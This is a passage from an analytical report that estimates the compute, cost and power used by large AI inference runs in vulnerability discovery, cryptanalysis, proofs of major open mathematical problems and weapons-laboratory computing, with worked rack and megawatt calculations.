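Here C_G is the cost of generating reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, N is the number of reports and π is the share that are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap scan costs $1,000 and flags 10,000 places, ten of which are real flaws, and that a person paid $100 an hour takes an hour to check each place. Each confirmed flaw then costs about $100,000. If a search with a better model cost $20,000 and produced 20 reports, ten of them real, each confirmed flaw would cost $2,200. Cheap models are therefore most competitive on memory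 errors, where a tool can replace most of the human checking.

Public evidence supports Anthropic more strongly on building exploits than on finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months). On discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

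Mythos Preview found few flaws in one heavily tested program and many in another. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Other AI scanners had already checked the code, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl had recently disclosed. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 bugs in Firefox, 180 of them highly serious, in a month when Mozilla fixed 423 from all sources. The model is probably better at finding flaws than its predecessors, especially because it can build an exploit to confirm a suspected flaw, but nobody has published a comparison on equal budgets.

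The dispute hardly matters for the footprint of a single search, because a few days on one rack is very little compute. It matters more for how many states could run one. If small models are good enough, any government with a few servers and some skilled staff can search a rival's software, but if the search needs a frontier model, the government has to build, buy or steal one first.

### When the search stops being small

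A state that wants to secure all the software it depends on has to keep searching after it finds the first useful flaw. At $20,000 per project, searching 1,000 projects would cost $20 million and searching 100,000 would cost $2 billion. The table converts these costs into compute using the two interpretations of the OpenBSD figure, 3 and 150 rack-hours per project, and assumes that the operator wants to finish within a month.

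| Projects | Cost | Rack-hours | Racks needed for a month | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 3 to 150 | 1, mostly idle | 0.1 MW |
| 1,000 | $20 million | 3,000 to 150,000 | 4 to 205 | 0.6 to 28 MW |
| 100,000 | $2 billion | 300,000 to 15 million | 410 to 20,500 | 55 MW to 2.8 GW |

At the high end of the last row, the search would need more than 40% of the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The low end is probably more accurate, because companies tend to quote such costs at customer prices. An operator who can wait a year needs only a twelfth as many racks, which would draw 5 to 230 megawatts for 100,000 projects. The search therefore stops being small somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 projects, depending mostly on how quickly the operator needs the results.

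A flat $20,000 is also too much for many projects, because OpenBSD is an entire operating system and many of them are small libraries. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Carlini and colleagues made a single run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. At $20 a run, that would cost $140,000, far less than the $20 million in the table. Mythos Preview still caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took full control of ten fully patched programs. A thin survey like this would serve an attacker looking for any way in well, and only a defender has a strong reason to pay for the other 99% of the search.

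Repeated and deeper searches raise the cost. Operators need to search changed files again after each update, and a better model may justify starting over. If AISI's pattern held for real software, raising the success rate per run by 25 percentage points would take about 25 times as many tokens, and the bill for 1,000 projects would rise from $20 million to $500 million.

Defenders may run short of people before they run short of chips. By April, Anthropic had thousands of reports of apparently serious flaws and had hired security professionals to check them before passing them on. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports, and they agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. However, the programs' maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. If each of 100,000 projects produced three dozen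 findings, there would be 3.6 million reports. Handling them at an hour each would take about 1,800 person-years of full-time work, not counting the time to write patches.

Pesoli and colleagues expect people's time for confirming reports, reviewing patches and releasing new versions to become the scarce resource. AI could take over some of this work, though that would require more inference, and Carlini and colleagues write that they may eventually have to relax their requirement for human review. An attacker has much less to do because it needs to confirm only the few flaws it plans to use and has reason to patch them only in its own systems.

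### Weaknesses in encryption

Most of the flaws above are programmers' mistakes. Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of an encryption method, so a success could affect every program that uses the method correctly. Success is harder to predict than in a search for software flaws, because a good cipher may have no weakness that matters, while a large program almost certainly contains some flaws. Outsiders can learn little from a failed attempt unless they know how much effort went into it.

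*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve attacks on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours and made the AES attacks 200 to 800 times better. Neither result affected any system in use.

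Each discovery cost about $100,000. On the same two readings as before, that corresponds to 15 to 750 rack-hours. Spread over 60 hours, the HAWK work would have occupied between a quarter of a rack and about a dozen racks, drawing at most 1.7 megawatts. If Anthropic also attacked ciphers it failed to break, the cost of the search should include those attempts, just as the cost of finding the OpenBSD flaw includes the 999 other runs.

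The findings that Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. US standards for protecting secret keys (ML-KEM) and signing data (ML-DSA) depend on it. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, which for a fixed number of components in the lattice has roughly the form

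n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. If n doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent on the right rises only from 64c to 81c. With an attack whose exponent grew in proportion to n, it would double. The discovery therefore means that making the components bigger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The attack does not make today's standards breakable. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256, and the review group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. This implies that c is well above 15, if smaller factors are ignored. Older attacks on the standards need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use these standards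 to do nothing for now, since a rushed change is more likely to introduce a mistake. The review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

Discovering an attack and carrying it out can take different hardware. An AI company can use ordinary GPUs to find a quantum attack, but carrying it out would take a large quantum computer, which nobody has. The review group's assessment gives no figure for the inference used in the discovery. The group asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Outsiders could then tell a cipher that survived a $10 million search from one that nobody had seriously attacked.

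On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the companies had warned the government privately. The NSA also urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for those systems must use such encryption from 1 January.

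The statement is hard to match with the published research. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice results. They note that the NSA referred to companies in the plural and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. The agencies may have worded the statement loosely, or a company may have found something it has not published. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

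Outsiders cannot estimate how much computing the undisclosed discoveries took, because they don't know the method and the agencies named neither the companies nor the systems affected. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. A state with such an archive would need to find a practical weakness only once to read years of old messages, which could make even a very large burst of inference worthwhile.

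## Hard research problems

Companies have published more about the compute used to solve mathematical problems than about any other large burst of inference. For several 2026 results, they reported the number of agents, hours and tokens. There is also little doubt about whether the inference worked, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line.

Few of these results have strategic value themselves, apart from those that bear on encryption. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, though some could follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. The costs of these results are still the best available guide to what a state might spend on a hard problem it cares about.

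### Ten results for $2,000

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. The problems range from how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space to how hard it is to find the nearest point of a lattice. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. If Sol's prices and hardware needs are like those assumed for the OpenBSD search, one rack could generate $2,000 worth of tokens in about 20 minutes.

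OpenAI's staff then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The $2,000 probably excludes both steps, since they came after the solutions.

The $2,000 figure also seems to exclude the problems that Astra failed to solve. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to be the price of each problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many others had cost as much without being solved. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, would add the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra. He quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success but said that it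 hadn't spent a lot on each. Failed attempts are inference and count fully towards the footprint, but development is a training cost.

### What the failures cost

When OpenAI released results on 372 more problems on 6 October, it also gave the number of problems its model had attempted, about 4,000 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts that to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

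If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, then

cost per result = cost per attempt × 4,000 ÷ 372 ≈ 10.8 × cost per attempt

That comes to between $1,100 and $11,000 per result. Only 63% of the 372 are full solutions, and counting just those raises the range to $1,700–$17,000. The true figures could be higher, since a model can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise run to its limit. If Astra's success rate in August was similar, the ten results cost about $21,000 rather than $2,000.

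The October exercise used little compute, even with the failures included. Four thousand attempts at 1 to 20 million tokens each is 4 to 80 billion tokens. One rack producing 125,000 tokens a second could generate that many in nine hours to a week.

The Riemann hypothesis, a much harder problem, dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and holds that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. In the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

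The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which a rack could generate in about four minutes. They did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Whether the money was well spent depends on which question the run is judged by. As an attempt to prove the hypothesis, it was one more failure, and its cost should be counted in the total cost of an eventual proof.

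### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI used far more inference on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the predicted speed grows without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

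On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, which was still in training and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. OpenAI's account of the run, which Willison discusses, describes separate groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

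One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that a flow can break down without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. When further training produced a better version of the model, the agents switched to it. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

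The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. Its solution was a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. The group reached it on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. All the problems together took 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

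### From 130 billion tokens to racks

Eighty-eight hours is 316,800 seconds, so the average rates were

130 billion ÷ 316,800 ≈ 410,000 tokens per second

410,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 41 tokens per second per agent

The table converts this into GB200 or GB300 racks at Epoch's three prompt lengths, for a model that costs as much to run as Kimi K2.6 and for one that costs ten times as much. The bottom row covers all the problems OpenAI attempted, assuming the work on them also fit into the 88 hours.

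| Work | 8,000-token prompts | 25,000-token prompts | 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, model like Kimi K2.6 | 1 rack (0.1 MW) | 3 racks (0.4 MW) | 39 racks (5 MW) |
| Navier–Stokes, ten times as costly | 10 racks (1.3 MW) | 33 racks (4.4 MW) | 390 racks (53 MW) |
| All problems, ten times as costly | 23 racks (3 MW) | 76 racks (10 MW) | 910 racks (120 MW) |

The rows for the model that needs more compute are more realistic, because OpenAI was using its most capable system. Nobody outside the company knows how large that system is, and the factor of ten is only a round number.

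The price OpenAI gave offers a rough check. A rack costs its owner about $134 an hour, or $11,800 for 88 hours. If "millions of dollars" means $2 million to $6 million of OpenAI's own hardware costs, the run occupied between 170 and 510 racks and drew 23 to 69 megawatts. But the executives may have multiplied tokens by customer prices, as Willison did, in which case the run used much less hardware. A few tens to a few hundred racks seems a fair estimate. Even 500 would be about 1% of the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI must have used chips it already had, since the first agents started within about a day of the rumour.

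The number of agents probably varied during the run. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports "as many as" 10,000 agents, which suggests a peak, and OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. A different number of agents would not change the average number of racks, which depends only on the tokens and the hours. If only 5,000 agents were active on average, each wrote 82 tokens a second instead of 41.

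The timing matters more. If the Euler group was among the first to start, its solution arrived after about 50 hours, and most of the Navier–Stokes tokens may have come in the remaining 38 hours. During those 38 hours, the rate would then have been about 950,000 tokens a second, and every figure in the two Navier–Stokes rows would be 2.3 times as high.

Prompt length is the biggest unknown. Dividing 130 billion tokens by 2.7 million messages gives about 48,000 output tokens per message, but Epoch assumed 1,000 output tokens for every prompt. If each message followed one long stretch of thinking, the racks spent much less time processing prompts than Epoch's figures imply, and the right-hand column is too high. If the agents stopped to run code dozens of times between messages, they were more like coding agents, and the overestimate is smaller.

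OpenAI gave no token count for the Euler result. At the same 41 tokens a second each, 100 agents would have written 4,100 tokens a second, or about 740 million in 50 hours. With the more compute-intensive model and 25,000-token prompts, the agents would occupy a third of one rack.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He has not disclosed how much computing it took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, in addition to an unpublished draft of over 250,000 pages. The blogger had spent $1,300 on a smaller result and guesses that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation, which would cost at least $1.3 million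 at the same prices.

The proof's length gives a lower bound on the tokens used. At 15 tokens per line of Lean and 650 per page of the draft (both guesses), writing both out once would take a little over 400 million tokens, less than an hour's work for a rack producing 125,000 tokens a second. The total must be much higher because of failed ideas and rewriting, but the length doesn't show how much higher. The Navier–Stokes run used 130 billion tokens to produce a 166-page paper, more than a million for each token in the paper. At a million to one, the Riemann proof would have needed nearly 1,000 racks for six weeks, even with a model that takes as little compute to run as Kimi K2.6. At a thousand to one, a single rack would have been enough. The lower ratio is more plausible, since much of a 250,000-page draft is probably routine detail, which takes far less searching than a new idea.

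The six-week figure comes from Alpöge's timeline, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had just published and ends on 16 November. Alpöge writes that he steered the work to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The inference bill therefore excludes his expert judgement about where to look and OpenAI's published result, both of which made the proof cheaper.

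### Why the cost varies so much

The table below compares the published cases. The last three costs use GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, and the Euler figures are based on the estimate above.

| Result | Agents | Time | Tokens | Cost at customer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten August results | not published | not published | not published | about $200 |
| Average October result | usually 1 | about 3 hours | 1 to 20 million | $100 to $1,000 |
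| Share of zeta zeros on the line | about 60 | 1.5 days for the main session | 31 million | $1,600 |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | 50 hours | 740 million | $37,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

The $6.5 million figure is more than 30,000 times the $200 one. Part of the gap arises because the figures for August and October leave out the problems that the model failed to solve, while the Navier–Stokes figure includes groups that were trying to prove the opposite of the truth. Correcting for this narrows the gap by a factor of about ten. Most of the rest comes from differences in the chance of success, which matters as much here as in the search for software flaws and can be tiny for famous problems. Harder problems also tend to need longer attempts, so each failure costs more. Leech and colleagues note that the most striking October result, which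 confined the zeros of the zeta function to a narrower strip, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it used far more than three hours of computing.

Nobody knows the probability of success in advance, so a sensible operator gives each of many problems a small budget and then concentrates on the few that look promising, as OpenAI did when the Euler solution appeared. Most of the spending can then go to one problem. At Leech and colleagues' prices, the 4,000 October attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, less than the Navier–Stokes run alone at customer prices.

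Finding a solution also takes less compute when you know that one exists. After OpenAI announced its ten results, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, a model already available to him, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Mowshowitz reports that it solved five of them within a day. Fable may have been capable of this all along, but until the announcement nobody had a good reason to choose those ten problems out of thousands. A rumour was enough to start the Navier–Stokes run. Willison wonders whether word of an unpublished solution might now lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first. A state that learns that a rival has solved a technical problem could similarly avoid spending money on searches for solutions that don't exist.

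### What a reliable checker adds

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own tests the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without that kind of review. An operator without access to experts would have had no way to tell which two proofs were correct.

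Generating more proofs would not have helped. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ [p + f × (1 − p)]

The share of accepted answers that are right does not depend on the number of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker wrongly passes 5% of the rest, only 2% of the accepted answers are right, whether the operator makes a thousand attempts or a billion. A large budget is worthwhile only if the rate at which the checker passes wrong answers (f) is well below the share of attempts that are right (p). Harder problems have a lower p, so they need a better checker as well as more tokens.

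Lean brings f very close to zero. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker verified the whole proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. A single large server without AI chips can do this.

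Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted a version in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. For a new problem, somebody has to write the formal statement first, and an error in it would make a valid proof useless.

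Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took too much work for this kind of checking to be practical for most research. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, compared with the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra needed. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-6 Astra's advantage, because the 17 hours are elapsed time and many agents may have been working at once.

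Checking each step of a proof saves even more compute than checking only at the end. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. If nobody can spot an error until the proof is complete, the chance of getting every step right is 1 in 2²⁰, so the operator needs about a million complete attempts. If the agent can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, it needs only about 40 tries at single steps. Real proofs are less straightforward, because a correct step may not bring the agent any closer to a complete proof. But the agents working on the zeta function used their thousands of numerical checks in roughly this way, which helps explain how a group of agents can use billions of tokens to make progress.

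### Research that takes longer to check

These results may extend to some research with military or industrial value. In May, when one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, OpenAI (2026) argued that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent would also be useful in physics, materials science and engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Some industrial problems meet that condition almost as well as mathematics does. A computer can measure a program's speed, or check a chip layout against the manufacturer's rules, within minutes or hours, so large bursts of inference should work well on such problems.

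Many engineering problems depend on simulations, which are less reliable. A simulation of airflow or of a new alloy is an approximation, so f is no longer close to zero. Searching harder can make the result worse, because the highest-scoring design out of a million may have scored well because of an error in the simulation. The operator then has to build and test the best candidates.

Slow physical testing can keep the useful amount of inference very small. Suppose a laboratory can test ten candidates a day, or 3,650 a year, and an agent spends 20 million output tokens on each, the top of the range for an October result. That is 73 billion tokens a year, or 2,300 a second, about 2% of what one rack can generate with 25,000-token prompts. Even a model that needed ten times as much compute per token would use only about a fifth of a rack. More chips would produce more candidates than the laboratory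 could test.

The operator could instead have the agents think longer about each candidate to avoid wasting tests. Using a thousand times as many tokens per candidate would take about 19 racks, or 185 racks drawing 25 megawatts all year with the costlier model. Thinking alone probably would not be worth that much, since larger budgets helped little on HealthBench, where a model cannot test its advice. The extra tokens would help mainly where the agents could check their ideas between tests against a good simulation, a large archive of earlier experiments, or something similar. A state with better test data could therefore get more from the same number of racks than a rival.

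## Weapons-relevant design

Weapons design depends on unusually slow and expensive tests, so a state that wants a new weapon may gain little from extra chips. The computing falls into three workloads. Language models read documents, write code and plan experiments. Specialised scientific models each make one kind of prediction, such as the shape of a protein or the strength of an alloy. Physical simulations calculate step by step how matter will behave, mostly on conventional supercomputers. The published compute figures come mostly from medicine and basic science, but they give a fair idea of the size of each workload.

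### Language models at the weapons laboratories

The best-documented case of a government running a frontier model for weapons research is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, published in January 2025, set out a plan to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, an Nvidia supercomputer at Los Alamos. In May, an OpenAI representative delivered the model's parameters in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The planned work included studying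 how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats.

Venado is small by commercial standards. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each with a GPU about as fast as an H100. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world has installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, so Venado has about one six-thousandth of the total. For agentic work, a GB300 rack can replace about 1,800 H100s, so roughly one and a half racks could match the whole machine.

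Venado still has ample capacity for the people who use it. It could generate about 178,000 tokens a second with a model that needed as much computing as Kimi K2.6 and prompts averaging 25,000 tokens. That is about a million tokens a day for each of the roughly 15,000 scientists who, according to OpenAI, work at the national laboratories, and only three of the laboratories use Venado. It could also generate the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run in eight and a half days, or in about 12 weeks with a model that needed ten times as much computing. These are upper limits on its output, because Venado is also used for other work, and the laboratories do not appear to have published how much of its time goes to language models.

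The arrangement also hides the queries from the company that built the model. Brandon Williams explains in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the laboratories run a licensed commercial model on computers with no connection to outside networks, and that only the US government can see its output. Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

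### Models of proteins and molecules

Specialised scientific models need little compute per prediction, and the same structure doesn't need to be predicted every day. *Proteome-scale Deployment of Protein Structure Prediction Workflows on the Summit Supercomputer* (Gao, 2022) describes using AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, on 35,634 proteins from three microbes and a plant. The job took under 4,000 node-hours. Each node is one of Summit's several thousand linked computers, so the job averaged less than seven minutes per protein on one node and would take about an hour in total on most of the machine.

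A much larger job produced training data for OpenFold3, an open program of the same type. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) used its El Capitan supercomputer and a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, to predict more than 41 million structures. *ElMerFold* (Dryden and Van Essen, 2025) estimated that this would take over a week on all of El Capitan. A week at the machine's usual 30 megawatts is about 5 gigawatt-hours. The 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 would use that much in under an hour. LLNL made the software 17 times faster, so if the estimate was for the original version, the job might have needed as little as ten hours.

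Searches for new drugs vary even more in how much compute they use. *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) mentions one system that screened 1.6 billion compounds in under a day on 26,000 GPUs, and another that screened 22 billion in 40 minutes on 256 nodes, about 2% of the Aurora supercomputer. The two probably did very different amounts of computation per compound, so the compute needed depends far more on the method than on the number of candidates. Even 26,000 GPUs would be less than 0.2% of the world's AI chips if each counted as an H100.

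The number of predictions can grow enormously without creating a lasting compute load. The research organisation Biohub has released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures, which other scientists can look up instead of computing them again. Good public figures for the compute used to run AI materials models are harder to find, so the claim that they need equally little rests mostly on analogy with protein models.

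### Physical simulation

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992 and in 1995 started a programme to keep its weapons safe and working without tests. NNSA presents the El Capitan supercomputer as a result of the computing effort that followed. LLNL (2024) lists its purposes as maintaining old warheads and designing their replacements, along with newer AI work such as materials discovery and assistants trained on classified data.

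Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that El Capitan has 87 racks and a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops (quintillion operations a second). One GB200 rack can reach 0.72 exaflops, but in 4-bit arithmetic. Supercomputers are ranked by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Many simulations need that precision because each step starts from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up. AI chips can do 64-bit arithmetic, but much more slowly, so a state with a large simulation programme has good reason to buy different machines for it.

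Those machines are hard to keep secret. Livermore had to arrange for more power to reach El Capitan's building, and Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, puts the machine's peak demand at 34.8 megawatts. Many owners also advertise their supercomputers by entering them in the TOP500, a public ranking. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine's speed, core count and location in Shenzhen. However, entry is voluntary, and the ranking does not show what a machine is used for.

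An estimate of China's computing that counts only AI chips, in H100-equivalents, would probably miss LineShine, the country's top simulation machine. LineShine has no GPUs or other accelerators because US export controls kept the centre from using American ones, yet 翁 reports that it is about 21% faster than El Capitan.

Smaller simulations are easier to miss. Anton 3, a computer built to simulate molecules, draws 400 kilowatts. The chip company Cerebras reports that one of its systems outperformed Anton 3 by 20% using 7% of the power, or about 28 kilowatts. A machine of that size could sit in an ordinary office building. Cerebras made the comparison on a task that suits its hardware, but the task has practical uses. According to insideHPC's *Sandia* (2024), Sandia researchers used Cerebras hardware for a record-breaking simulation with possible applications in tougher metals.

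Researchers increasingly combine language models with simulation. NEI Magazine describes a project at Livermore in which semi-autonomous AI agents help a physicist design fusion experiments. If an agent wrote 20,000 tokens to set up one simulation and interpret the result, a rack generating 125,000 tokens a second would produce the text in 0.16 seconds and use about 6 watt-hours. If the simulation occupied 1% of El Capitan for an hour, it would use 300,000 watt-hours. Even if the model used a hundred times as much energy, it would account for a fraction of a percent of the electricity.

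Agents could therefore increase the load on known supercomputers far more than the load on AI chips, since they can propose simulations day and night. But a specialised model trained on past simulations can sometimes predict the result of a new one with a tiny fraction of the computation, and a laboratory that trusted its predictions could run fewer simulations.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Most of its work is civilian, but seven of its first 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. These seven include searching old test records, scheduling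 experiments, detecting smuggled nuclear material and speeding up the handover from weapon designers to manufacturers.

The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. Vox describes it as a $320 million initiative when it was announced, and by July Burt (2026) put it at $5 billion in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits.

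At the retail price of $4 an hour, the whole $2.4 billion would rent about 68,000 GB200 GPUs for a year, or 950 racks drawing 128 megawatts. The true figure must be lower, because part of the money is for tools, but even a tenth as many GPUs would exceed Venado's capacity many times over. This work would run in commercial data centres alongside other customers' work.

The government's own capacity is also growing. In July, NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, both based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. They will run simulations and AI agents on the same hardware, so an observer who knows their size still won't know how much inference they do. Argonne, another national laboratory, has proposed a centre with 100,000 GPUs, about 40 times as many as Venado. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing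 Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that private investors would pay for most of it. At the 1.87 kilowatts SemiAnalysis lists for each GB200, the centre would need 187 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide.

Some classified work is moving off the US nuclear weapons laboratories' own machines. In June 2026, NNSA opened a cloud service with Amazon Web Services for data classified as Secret, including restricted nuclear data (NNSA, 2026). A list of government supercomputers therefore no longer covers every place where such work can run. Little comparable information is public about weapons laboratories in China or Russia, and the American example may be a poor guide to them.

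### Materials, testing and production

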